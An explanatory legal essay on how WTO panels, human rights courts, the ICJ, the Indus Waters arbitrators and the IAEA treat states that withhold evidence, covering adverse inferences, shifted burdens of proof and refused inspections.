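The United States withheld evidence from the panel in *US – Wheat Gluten*, which WTO members adopted in January 2001. The American government had limited wheat gluten imports after its International Trade Commission found that they were injuring American producers. The published version of the Commission's report omitted companies' confidential data. According to vLex's *World Trade Organization*, the panel adopted rules limiting access to approved people so that it could see the omitted data. The United States still did not supply everything the panel had requested.

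The European Communities argued that the panel should have drawn inferences against the United States for refusing to provide information. The Appellate Body strongly criticised the refusal but rejected the argument. It held that a refusal is an important fact, but that a panel must weigh it with all the others and errs if it ignores those other facts. It also held that the appellant in such a case must identify the facts from which the panel should have drawn an inference, specify the inference, and explain why failing to draw it was an error of law. The European Communities had not done this.

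Together the two rulings allow a panel to draw an adverse inference but make one very hard to obtain on appeal. The United States still lost on one point related to the missing data. The Commission had to divide costs between gluten and the other products made from the same flour, and the panel had relied on American lawyers' explanations, given during the hearings, of how it did so. The Appellate Body held that the explanation had to be in the Commission's published report. This requirement puts pressure on a government without anyone having to infer what the withheld information contains, because a decision that must be justified in public fails if the justification is missing.

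Panels sometimes count a refusal to provide information against the party that refused. In *Turkey – Rice* (2007), the United States alleged that Turkey was refusing to grant the certificates importers needed to bring in rice. The panel repeatedly asked for records of what officials had granted and refused. Turkey would not provide them, and the panel took this into account when it found against Turkey. By then the United States had already made out a prima facie case.

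### Facts available in trade investigations

If a foreign company sells a product abroad for less than it charges at home, which trade lawyers call dumping, the importing country may impose an extra duty equal to the difference. It may also impose a duty to offset a subsidy. When the company withholds the prices and costs needed to calculate the rate, officials use the facts available.

Suppose an exporter will not disclose the prices it charges in its home market. The domestic firms that complained allege a dumping margin of 80%, published price lists suggest 25%, and exporters who cooperated had margins of around 12%. The WTO agreement on dumping requires officials to treat second-hand information, such as the complaint, with "special circumspection" and to check it against independent sources where practicable. Under the agreement, a company that does not cooperate may also end up worse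 off than one that does. The officials could therefore settle on 25%, about twice the cooperating firms' margin, but it would be hard to defend choosing 80% merely because it is the highest number.

WTO judges developed these limits over about fifteen years. In *US – Hot-Rolled Steel* (2001), the Appellate Body held that investigators cannot reject information solely because it missed a deadline, if a company still submitted it within a reasonable time. In *Mexico – Rice* (2005), it held that any substitute must reasonably replace the missing information, in subsidy investigations as well as dumping ones. In 2012, a panel applied the same idea to China, whose officials had assumed that American steelmakers received the full benefit of various subsidy programmes, including some that the record suggested they had not used. The panel ruled that a company's failure to cooperate does not permit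 findings with no basis in fact.

American law is different. The Department of Commerce may draw an adverse inference against a company that has not done its best to cooperate, a practice known as "adverse facts available". Since 2015 the statute has expressly freed the department from estimating what the duty rate would have been had the company cooperated, and the rate need not reflect commercial reality. The rate serves as a deterrent, because a company whose true dumping margin is 60% would have reason to withhold its books if officials could charge it no more than 25%.

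China challenged the practice as a general rule, and in 2016 a panel held that China had not shown that such a rule existed. The Appellate Body reversed that finding the following year, as Third World Network reported, but did not decide whether the rule violated the Anti-Dumping Agreement.

### US – Supercalendered Paper (2020)

A narrower version of the American practice came before the Appellate Body in a case about supercalendered paper, the glossy kind used in magazines. When the Department of Commerce investigates subsidies, its questionnaire asks whether the company has received any other form of government assistance, and officials then visit the company to check the answers. If they found assistance that the company had not mentioned, they would often refuse to accept further information about it, infer from the omission that it was an unlawful subsidy and add it to the duty.

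The Appellate Body ruled against the practice in February 2020 because a company's failure to report assistance does not show that the assistance justifies a duty. Assistance justifies a duty only if a government provided it, it conferred a benefit and it was specific to certain firms or industries. If an auditor finds an unreported ledger entry reading "provincial grant, 40,000 dollars", the company's answer was incomplete, but a training grant open to every employer in the province would not be specific. Officials cannot tell from the omission which kind of grant it was, and the company might have been able to explain if they had let it. The United States told other members that it did not accept the document as a valid Appellate Body report. In October 2022 arbitrators approved a formula that would let Canada retaliate if the United States used the practice again.

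### The right to keep security information secret

Article XXI is the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect those interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

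Governments used the right to secrecy as early as 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that American export controls discriminated against it and asked for details. The United States replied that naming the goods it considered most strategic would harm its security. The other members rejected the complaint by a large majority.

Whether a panel may draw an adverse inference when a member relies on paragraph (a) is unsettled. The security rulings published by the end of 2022 did not depend on the answer. One textual argument for allowing the inference is that paragraph (a) limits what the GATT requires, whereas the duty to answer a panel comes from the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which has no security exception of its own. A panel could also reason that the paragraph excuses a member from disclosing information but does not entitle the member to win without it.

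The argument against adverse inference is stronger when the complainant has little evidence besides the refusal. Suppose a state bank lends to a shipyard that builds both frigates and ferries, and another member complains that the loan subsidises ferry exports. The government refuses to release the contract because it would reveal the frigate programme. If the complainant knows only that the loan exists, as Brazil did with ASA, a finding against the government would rest entirely on its use of a treaty right, which would leave that right with very little value. If the shipyard's accounts show that it borrowed at 2% while its bonds were yielding 7%, the panel can find a benefit on that evidence without drawing an inference from the refusal. The government then has to decide whether keeping the contract secret is worth losing the point.

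A bare claim of secrecy should not be enough to justify withholding information from a panel. In a footnote to its report on the Canadian aircraft programmes, the WTO panel accepted that a member might consider itself justified in withholding information for reasons such as national security, but expected that member to "explain clearly the basis for the need to protect that information". The remark was not part of the decision, because Canada had claimed cabinet privilege rather than security. It still suggests a workable approach, since a government can usually explain why a frigate contract, for example, is sensitive without revealing what is in it.

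### What security panels accept as an explanation

The security cases so far have concerned paragraph (b), where a member uses the exception to defend its own actions. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia had forced Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus and had banned some transit. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security decisions. It was also reluctant to describe the emergency. It referred to events in 2014, posed a similar situation as a hypothetical, and pointed to passages in a document about Ukraine's trade policy.

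The panel rejected the claim that it had no power. It held that the existence of a war or other emergency is an objective question that a panel can decide. The member chooses its own security interests but must do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more the member must explain. The measure must also be at least a plausible way of protecting those interests.

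The panel accepted Russia's hints about the emergency because it could identify the emergency without Russia's help. The conflict with Ukraine was public knowledge, the UN General Assembly had recognised that it involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia over it. The panel did not treat Russia's evasiveness as a sign of bad faith, and it ruled in Russia's favour.

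A panel applied the same approach the following year in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, under an identical clause in the WTO agreement on intellectual property. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was retransmitting the sports channels of the Qatari company beIN. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar in 2017 and refused to engage with it in the case. The panel accepted Qatar's evidence, which Saudi Arabia did not rebut, that people under Saudi jurisdiction ran the pirate service. It also accepted that measures preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve the policy of ending all contact with Qatar. But it saw no connection between that policy and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, so the defence failed on that point.

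In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and over its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as Chinese. The United States argued that a member alone decides whether the security exception applies. It had published reports explaining the metal tariffs, so the problem was more what the information showed than a lack of it. The panels found that neither global overcapacity in steel nor the tensions over Hong Kong were serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations.

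A state can therefore succeed with a thin explanation when public facts fill the gap, as they did for Russia. This is a sensible use of the burden of proof, but it protects the governments whose emergencies are most visible. A state that knows of a real threat only from secret intelligence would be worse off, because the panel would have no public evidence of the emergency and the state could not disclose its own.

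### Where appeals stand

The Appellate Body no longer functions. The United States, which accused it of exceeding its powers, blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 it was left with fewer than the three members it needs to hear an appeal. The last member's term ended in November 2020. A losing government can still file an appeal, but nobody can hear it, so the panel's report never becomes binding. Saudi Arabia filed such an appeal in 2020, though it and Qatar later ended the dispute. The United States filed such appeals in January 2023 against the rulings on metals and Hong Kong.

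Some WTO members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves. The group includes the European Union, China, Japan, Brazil and Canada, but not the United States or India. In disputes between members outside the group, a panel can still infer that withheld documents were damaging, but the government that withheld them can block the ruling by appealing.

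## Courts and tribunals that move the burden to the state holding the facts

A human rights case is usually brought by an individual, or by the relatives of someone who has disappeared, against the government whose police or soldiers they accuse. The government holds the custody registers and the orders, and it employs most of the witnesses. In a trade dispute, both sides are governments with lawyers and statisticians. Human rights judges have therefore been readier than the International Court of Justice or WTO panels to make a government explain what happened, and to rule against it if it does not. A few tribunals that hear disputes between states have done something similar on narrower points, most recently in the case between Pakistan and India over dams.

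### A disappearance in Honduras

On 12 September 1981, armed men in civilian clothes seized Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in a car park in Tegucigalpa, Honduras, and drove him away in a car without number plates. His family never saw him again, and the government denied holding him. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which investigates complaints in the Americas, took the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The Court decided *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* in 1988.

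In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights began with the ordinary rule that the Inter-American Commission, as the accuser, had to prove its case. But people who carry out forced disappearances also try to destroy the evidence, so a court that insisted on direct proof could rarely establish one. The judges therefore let the Commission prove its case in two steps. It first had to show that Honduran officials carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, which it did with witnesses and other evidence that between 100 and 150 people had vanished from 1981 to 1984, typically after plain-clothes men took them away in unmarked cars. It then had to connect Velásquez's disappearance to that practice, and the judges accepted circumstantial evidence of the connection.

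Honduras had filed some documents in support of its preliminary objections but none on the facts. The judges held that a government cannot rely on a gap in the evidence that the complainant could fill only with the government's help. They added that they could treat silence or evasive answers as an admission unless the record contradicted it, and that the way Honduras had defended itself would have been enough to prove many of the allegations. They preferred not to rest the judgment on that, and instead admitted late evidence, ordered more, and found Honduras responsible on the record as a whole.

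A second judgment on Honduras, the following year, shows how much the complainant still had to prove. Francisco Fairén Garbi and Yolanda Solís Corrales, two Costa Ricans, vanished in December 1981 while travelling through Honduras towards Mexico. The same judges had already found that officials were making people disappear in those years, and they thought the government's investigation was poor. But there was no evidence that the authorities had watched or suspected the two travellers, or that anyone had seized them on Honduran soil. The judges therefore held that the Commission had not proved Honduras responsible. A government's silence could add to other evidence, but it could not replace evidence linking the victim to the state.

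### The European duty to cooperate

The European Court of Human Rights requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but presumptions of fact that the government fails to rebut can meet that standard. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), a taxi driver, Agit Salman, died with a broken breastbone within about a day of his arrest by police in Adana. The government said that he had died of a heart attack and that an attempt to revive him had caused the fracture, but the medical evidence did not support this account. The Court held Turkey responsible because the authorities, who alone knew what had happened in custody, had not given a satisfactory and convincing explanation.

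The applicant still has to show that the person was in custody, which governments accused of disappearances usually deny. In *Timurtaş v. Turkey* (2000) a father had a photocopy of a gendarmerie report that named his missing son among the people detained. The government disputed the copy, saying that its reference number belonged to a different, secret document, which it refused to produce. The judges inferred that the photocopy was genuine. This was a much easier inference than the one Bosnia had sought from Serbia's blacked-out minutes, because the father could say exactly what the withheld page contained.

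Two provisions support this practice. Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges governments to furnish "all necessary facilities" for the Court's examination of a case. Rule 44C of the Court's rules allows judges to draw whatever inferences they consider appropriate when a party withholds evidence, fails to volunteer relevant information or does not take part effectively. A refusal can therefore be a breach in itself, evidence, or both. Two cases about state secrets had different outcomes on this point.

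### Secrecy claims over Katyn and a CIA prison

In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners in the Katyn forest and elsewhere. Russian prosecutors opened an investigation in 1990 and closed it in 2004 with a decision that officials then classified as top secret. Relatives of the victims complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which asked Russia for a copy of the decision. Russia refused, citing its secrecy laws.

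In *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), the judges accepted that they were not well placed to second-guess a government's view of its national security, and looked instead at how carefully anyone in Russia had examined the claim. The Russian courts had checked only that the officials who classified the withheld decision had the power to do so. They had not asked why a decision about events more than seventy years old still needed protection, or weighed that need against the public interest in a historic crime. Russia could also have redacted the sensitive passages or sent a summary. The judges found unanimously that it had breached Article 38.

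The breach helped the relatives little. A majority held that the Court had no power to judge the quality of the investigation, because the killings came long before the Convention existed and nothing important enough to revive the duty to investigate had happened since Russia joined it in 1998. Important new evidence found after 1998 could have revived that duty. The classified decision, which closed the investigation in 2004, was an obvious place to look for such evidence, so Russia arguably gained from withholding it. The judges could have counted the refusal against Russia on this point but chose not to.

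The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014). Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi whom the United States accuses of organising the bombing of a warship, claimed that the CIA had held and tortured him at a secret site in Poland from December 2002 to June 2003. The Polish government would neither confirm nor deny this. The judges requested material from Poland's own criminal investigation, offered to keep it confidential and held a closed hearing. Poland answered that the Court's rules did not protect secret documents well enough, and withheld most of what the judges had requested.

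In *Al Nashiri v. Poland*, the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights and also drew inferences against Poland. Al-Nashiri could give almost no evidence because he was held at Guantánamo Bay. But his lawyers had flight records of a jet that flew from Bangkok through Dubai to a small Polish airport on 5 December 2002, a partly declassified report by the CIA's inspector general, the results of a Council of Europe inquiry and testimony from experts who had spent years reconstructing the CIA's secret detention programme. The Court considered this enough to require an explanation, and Poland offered none. The Court found the allegations proven beyond reasonable doubt and awarded al-Nashiri 100,000 euros.

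The two cases differ mostly in the other evidence. The judges in *Al Nashiri* had a detailed account from independent sources and could ask Poland to contradict it. Poland's complaint about the rules still had some merit, and the Court did not add a special procedure for highly sensitive documents, Rule 44F, until 2023.

### Blaškić and the single judge

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had developed a fuller form of confidential review in 1997. Its prosecutors were trying Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, and wanted documents from Croatia, so a judge issued a subpoena to the Croatian state and its defence minister. Croatia objected that nobody could subpoena a sovereign state and that it alone could decide what its security required.

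The appeal judges agreed with Croatia that the tribunal could not subpoena a state, since it had no means of punishing one. But the Security Council had created the tribunal and obliged every state to cooperate with it, so the judges could issue binding orders and report to the Council any state that disobeyed. They rejected a general right to withhold evidence on security grounds, because most of the evidence in a war crimes trial is military and such a right would have let governments decide which trials could take place.

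They then suggested how a court could respect a genuine secret. The government would show the documents to one judge, in private, without the prosecution or the defence and with no transcript. The judge would return any document that was irrelevant, or whose relevance mattered less than its secrecy, without filing it in the tribunal's registry. The government could black out parts of the rest. A state acting in good faith could refuse to show the judge one or two exceptionally delicate documents of little relevance. The responsible minister would then have to sign a statement saying that he had personally read the document, summarising its contents, and explaining why it mattered little to the trial and why the state wanted to withhold it.

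A government with a real secret loses little by letting a judge review its documents privately, so refusing is harder to excuse than refusing to hand them to an opponent. But the parties have to trust the judge's view of whether a page they have never seen would have helped them. The judge may not be able to tell, because the importance of an order sometimes becomes clear only when it is read beside another document in the defence's files.

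The Blaškić case shows the risk of guessing what a closed archive contains. In 2000 the trial judges sentenced him to 45 years. On appeal his lawyers relied on new evidence, much of it from Croatian archives that had opened after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999. In 2004 the appeal judges overturned most of the convictions, including the one for ordering the massacre at Ahmići, and reduced the sentence to nine years. Croatia had withheld documents that helped Blaškić, so it would have been wrong to infer that the missing papers would hurt his case. It would also have been unfair, since he did not control them.

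### A state that stays away

Russia took part in the early stages of the case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought to the European Court over the war in eastern Ukraine and the shooting down of Flight MH17, which killed 298 people in July 2014. It stopped participating after it launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and the Council of Europe, the Court's parent body, expelled it. Russia remained answerable for events up to 16 September 2022, when it ceased to be a party to the Convention.

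In July 2025 the judges found Russia responsible for killings, torture, rape, the transfer of Ukrainian children to Russia and the destruction of flight MH17. They also found that Russia had breached Article 38 by refusing to cooperate, and held that they could draw inferences from its silence. The applicants still had to satisfy the Court on the evidence, even though nobody contested their claims. The extensive evidence included UN reports and witness accounts. On MH17 the judges could also use the work of a Dutch-led criminal investigation and of the Dutch court that had tried four suspects. They did not need to settle whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because Russia was responsible for the acts of both.

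With that much evidence, the inferences probably had little effect on the broad findings. They matter more on points where the missing facts are in Russian files, such as why a particular prisoner died. Also, because Russia was absent, nobody challenged the applicants' witnesses, and the judges had to do some of that work themselves.

### Diallo: records that an honest authority would have

The International Court of Justice also moved part of the burden in a case about Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman who had lived in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for 32 years. Zaire's government arrested him in November 1995 and expelled him in January 1996. Guinea sued on his behalf, alleging among other things that the authorities had ignored the safeguards the law gave him.

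A claimant may be unable to prove that officials never did something. In its 2010 judgment in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)*, the International Court of Justice held that a claimant generally need not prove that a public authority failed to provide a procedural guarantee it owed someone, because an authority that followed the procedure can usually produce documents to show it. The Court added that a missing document does not always mean the authority neglected its duty, since some duties do not normally generate documents and records disappear with time.

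In the Diallo case, the effect of moving the burden varied from claim to claim. Guinea said that Diallo's first detention had lasted 66 days. Congo disputed this but produced no evidence that it had released him sooner, and the judges accepted Guinea's account. Congo also asserted, without evidence, that its officials had told Diallo orally of his right to contact his consulate, and the judges found a breach. But Guinea lost on its allegation that guards had mistreated and threatened him. A state would not have records showing that its guards made no threats, so Congo's lack of records was not evidence against it, and Guinea had too little evidence of its own.

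The rule works because, when the law or ordinary practice requires a document, an innocent explanation for its absence is weak. It is narrower than the European rule on custody, under which a government must explain an injury whether or not it keeps records of such injuries.

### The Indus dams

In the case between Pakistan and India, the disputed facts are forecasts made by the state that benefits from them. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 obliges India to let the waters of the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab flow to Pakistan, but allows it to build run-of-river power plants on them. These plants use the river's flow and may store only a little water, which the treaty calls "pondage". They save this water when demand for electricity is low and use it when demand is high. The pondage may not exceed twice what the plant needs to generate the power that the river can support at its lowest average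 flow.

The pondage a plant needs depends on when India expects to run it. Suppose the low flow is 100 cubic metres a second, or 8.64 million cubic metres a day. A plant that ran at a steady rate would need no pondage. Now suppose India forecasts low demand for electricity at weekends, so the plant will release 30% of the flow on Saturday and Sunday and save the rest for the working week. It would need to store about 12 million cubic metres, and the treaty would let India build storage for about 24 million. From Monday to Friday the plant would release 128% of the flow. This schedule would satisfy the treaty's general limits, which require daily releases to be between 30% and 130% of inflow and weekly releases to equal inflow. India could therefore justify a large reservoir by assuming low weekend demand. Pakistan fears that large reservoirs would give India control over the timing of its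 water.

India argued in earlier proceedings that any schedule was acceptable if the plant could meet the release limits. In August 2025 the Court of Arbitration rejected this and held that India must use a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" forecast of the plant's capacity and its load, meaning the pattern of demand it will serve. India had declared the treaty "in abeyance" after gunmen attacked people in Indian-administered Kashmir that April, but the Court held that this did not limit its power to decide the case.

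Pakistan believed that India's own records would show the forecasts were inflated. On 29 January 2026, the tribunal ordered India to produce the logbooks of the Baglihar and Kishenganga plants by 9 February or explain its refusal, according to Geo News' *IWT dispute* (2026). India did neither, and it did not attend the hearing in The Hague on 2 and 3 February. The Express Tribune's *India skips IWT case proceedings at The Hague* (2026) reported that the tribunal had warned of adverse inferences, but the tribunal's summary of the order in its May award mentions no such warning.

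The tribunal did not have to decide what to infer from India's silence, because Pakistan supplied the logbooks in March. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026) records that India had filed the Kishenganga logs in July 2024 and the Baglihar logs in January 2025 with the neutral expert, in proceedings that India itself had begun. The expert let Pakistan pass the logs to the tribunal on condition that it kept them confidential. It helped that the plants had produced the logs in their ordinary operation. Material written for one case can mislead when a party discloses selected parts of it in another, as the Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 22* (2026) noted in dealing with a later request for 50 letters, transcripts and other papers.

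Pakistan argued that the logs showed the pools were much larger than the plants needed. By its analysis, Baglihar used less than 30% of its operating pool 99% of the time, and Kishenganga needed more than 1 million cubic metres only 1% of the time, though India had designed its pool for about 7.5 million. The arbitrators asked for the underlying figures and found several problems. Nobody had measured how much water flowed into the reservoirs, and the surveys of the reservoir beds were coarse. Pakistan had measured the drawdown sometimes from the week's starting level and sometimes from its highest. It had also counted periods of high flow as zero use instead of leaving them out, which lowered its usage figure.

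The arbitrators wrote that the data raised "considerable questions and concerns" about the size of the reservoirs, but they drew no conclusion about how much water India had used. At this stage they were interpreting the treaty in general and did not have to judge any particular plant, so they left the logs for a later phase or for the neutral expert. The outcome shows a weakness in treating the logbooks as decisive evidence. If India had refused to produce them and the tribunal had inferred the worst, the tribunal would have credited Pakistan with a stronger case than the documents have so far supported.

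### Two presumptions

At the February hearing, Pakistan asked for a rule that would make such inferences unnecessary. Under this rule, the tribunal would presume that India's forecast was unrealistic if India failed to supply the information behind it, or supplied far too little. Pakistan had not asked for this in its written argument.

The Court of Arbitration reached much the same result through the burden of proof, without adopting the presumption in those words. Its reasoning follows the treaty's procedure, under which India must send Pakistan specified data, with an explanation of its calculation, at least six months before construction. Pakistan must then state any objection in writing. If the two countries' commissioners cannot settle the matter, either side can take it further, and India, "as the proponent of the design and construction", must then show that its reservoir is within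 the limit. If India has not provided the information, it fails to meet that burden, and its forecast is not realistic, well-founded and defensible.

The last step goes further than an ordinary failure of proof, which would only leave the forecast unproven. It makes sense because the standard requires a forecast to be well-founded, which means that something must support it. A forecast that India will not support fails that test even if it later turns out to be accurate, so the arbitrators did not have to guess what India's files contained. WTO judges reasoned similarly when they required American officials to publish an explanation of their findings on wheat gluten.

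The presumption Pakistan wanted would have applied as soon as India sent an inadequate notice, whereas the burden of proof matters only if Pakistan objects and the dispute continues. Whether India could correct an inadequate notice later is not entirely clear, because the arbitrators referred to a failure to provide data in the notice, in talks or in litigation without saying whether data provided at one stage would make up for its absence at another. The sensible reading is that late data would count, since the burden decides only what is still unproven at the end. The holding appears in the reasoning and not in the list of formal findings, but the tribunal had ruled in 2025 that reasoning which clarifies a decision also binds the parties.

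The arbitrators created a presumption in India's favour that a forecast complies if it has the plant supplying power at times of peak demand every day and week, and spreading its output across the days, weekends included, in line with actual demand on the grid. India can depart from this pattern, but then it has to justify the forecast with specific information and data, for instance by showing that a plant would back up wind and solar power, or serve one industrial complex or a remote town. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's official summary, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), describes the award as unanimous, binding and without appeal.

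This legal device ties how much a state must explain to how unusual its claim is. India can file an ordinary schedule with little explanation, but it has to produce evidence if it wants the quiet weekends of the invented plant above. Pakistan can also check the ordinary schedule without India's help, because a state-owned Indian company records demand on the grid and Pakistan obtained the hourly figures for January 2024 to June 2025. It found that weekend demand averaged 99% of the weekly mean in 18 dry-season weeks.

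A state could abuse a presumption of compliance by filing a model forecast and then not following it. The risk is smaller here because the forecast fixes the size of the reservoir, and India cannot later hold back more water than the reservoir can store. The award does not set out how Pakistan could rebut the presumption. Pakistan could perhaps use the logbooks of existing plants, since the arbitrators said that India's past use of pondage might matter when a tribunal judges a particular design.

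The arbitrators rejected several of Pakistan's arguments even though India did not take part. They pieced together India's views from the minutes of the two countries' commission and from earlier disputes. Pakistan wanted every forecast to assume that one turbine was out of service for maintenance and that the rest ran at their most efficient speed. These assumptions helped it arrive at a permitted pondage of between 4.20 and 7.72 million cubic metres at one planned plant, Kiru, compared with India's figure of 20.22 million. The arbitrators held that a forecast should not be artificially small either. They also thought that Pakistan had read too much into its averages, because weekend demand had ranged from 93% to 103% of the mean and an individual plant need not follow the pattern of the whole grid.

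This may not affect how any dam is built. Pakistan complains that India is speeding up work on its Ratle plant, and in April 2026 the tribunal heard Pakistan's request for an order against certain construction steps.

### Why these judges go further

The most important reason is the kind of duty involved. States must not commit genocide, and a claimant has to prove that a state did so. Honduras, by contrast, had a duty to protect people and investigate disappearances, Congo had to tell Diallo about his consulate, and India has to explain its calculations. When a state has a duty to explain and doesn't, its silence is already part of the breach, so judges need to infer little more to rule against it.

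The missing facts were also fairly ordinary. A government that has treated a prisoner properly will usually have records to show it, and an engineer who has sized a reservoir will have a load forecast. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, by contrast, the claimant needed proof of who directed a massacre, and an innocent government might have had nothing that could settle the question. A mistake also does less harm in the ordinary cases. If the Indus tribunal is wrong about a forecast, India builds a smaller reservoir than it was entitled to, which is far less serious than a mistaken finding of genocide.

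Lawyers who oppose shifting the burden in disputes between states can point out that in a human rights case only the state can be accused. Velásquez's family had no secret files and could not use Honduran documents to plan a war, as a rival state might. Suppose two neighbours promise not to lay mines in the strait between them, and each would like to read the other's patrol logs. If a thinly supported complaint were enough to shift the burden, either state could accuse the other and gain either way, by winning the case or by seeing the logs. Governments would then have a reason to complain without suspecting a breach, and an innocent state would have a good reason to withhold its logs.

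The difference depends on whether one side holds most of the facts, not on the number of states in the case. Ukraine and Russia were at war, and India and Pakistan have fought several wars, yet in both cases the judges required the state with the facts to explain itself. India builds the plants and Pakistan lies downstream, so Pakistan has no forecasts of this kind for India to demand. The treaty lists what India has to send, which limits speculative requests from Pakistan, and a schedule of electricity demand reveals much less than a patrol log. In 2024 the tribunal had also ordered Pakistan to produce several categories of its own records, and Pakistan did so, with a memorandum explaining what it had left out.

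The objection is much stronger for the two navies, which owe each other the same duty and hold the same kind of secret. Before asking either navy for an explanation, a court would need more than a bare accusation, such as the flight records the European judges had in *Al Nashiri*. It would also need a way to read the logs without passing them to the other navy, such as review by a single judge, as in *Blaškić*. Without either safeguard, the navy that complained first would have the advantage.

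## How arms control bodies treat a refused inspection

Each party to an arms control treaty would like to see inside the other's bases, so the drafters of these treaties tried to settle in advance how far a state must open a suspected site and how it may protect unrelated secrets. When a state refuses an inspection anyway, inspectors rarely conclude that it is hiding a weapon. Usually, either the inspectors report that they could not verify compliance or governments treat the refusal as a breach in itself.

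### The IAEA's two paragraphs

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of these states signs an agreement with the agency based on the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared facilities. If the state's information is inadequate, the agency may ask for a special inspection, which can extend to other places. This resembles a challenge inspection, except that the agency requests it, not a rival government. The state must consult the agency at once, but the extra access needs the state's agreement, and a disagreement can go to arbitration.

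Paragraph 18 stops a state from using arbitration to stall. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors can decide that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification and call on the state to take it without delay, even while a dispute procedure is under way. If the state still refuses, the Board can turn to paragraph 19, under which it need only find that the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted nothing to weapons. It may then report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, and can also cut off the agency's assistance or suspend the state's membership rights.

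Paragraph 19 requires the Board to consider how much assurance earlier inspections provided and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. But the state cannot take the resulting finding to arbitration.

According to *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022), which draws on a history of the negotiations, the drafters of paragraph 19 chose its wording because they doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion. Inspectors are far more likely to find traces of suspicious work than a bomb. The paragraph was meant to let the Board act when the agency had done what it could and suspicion remained.

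Read literally, the paragraph would cover many innocent states. No inspectorate can verify that a country has no undeclared plutonium anywhere, and for dozens of countries the IAEA confirms each year only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. Carlson reads the paragraph more narrowly, as requiring "sufficient suspicion" of diversion. On that reading, uncertainty alone is not enough for a referral, but a refusal often turns uncertainty into suspicion.

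A refusal can also be enough by itself to put a state in breach. Carlson argues that a state which blocks a special inspection, or ignores a call under paragraph 18, has frustrated the whole agreement and so committed a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. He thinks it reasonable to suspect that such a state is concealing diversion, but the Board does not have to decide whether it is. A government with a good reason to limit access temporarily, such as a serious safety problem, can make other arrangements with the agency under a separate clause, which no government had used by 2022.

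### North Korea's two waste sites

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit safeguards inspectors until 1992. It told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. The inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon and measured how far the plutonium on the wipes had decayed. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium there several times between 1989 and 1991. The waste from that work would have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made, and American satellite photographs showed two sites nearby that looked like waste stores.

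On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military facilities unconnected to its nuclear programme. The Board examined the photographs in a closed session and on 25 February declared access essential and urgent, giving North Korea a month to comply. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council, along with the agency's inability to verify that no diversion had taken place.

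The wipe samples had given the Board grounds for suspicion before the refusal, but it did not find that North Korea was hiding plutonium. The refusal mainly gave the Board a basis for acting. An adverse inference would have added little, because the important question was quantity, and the Board could not tell from a refusal to show the waste whether it came from a few hundred grams of plutonium or the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

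The referral achieved less than the Board had wanted, and the inspectors never got into the two sites. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze work at Yongbyon but postponed full compliance with safeguards until two new power reactors were well advanced, a stage they never reached. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

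The Board has since used both paragraphs against Iran. In November 2022 it called action "essential and urgent" (IAEA, 2023). In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance, citing the agency's inability to verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

### Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely.

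Syria then refused a second visit and kept inspectors away from three other places that the agency suspected were connected to the building, saying that all the sites were military. The agency answered that a safeguards agreement has no exception for military sites, and offered to arrange visits that would protect secrets. Satellite images showed that after the agency first asked to see the three places, Syria landscaped them and removed large containers.

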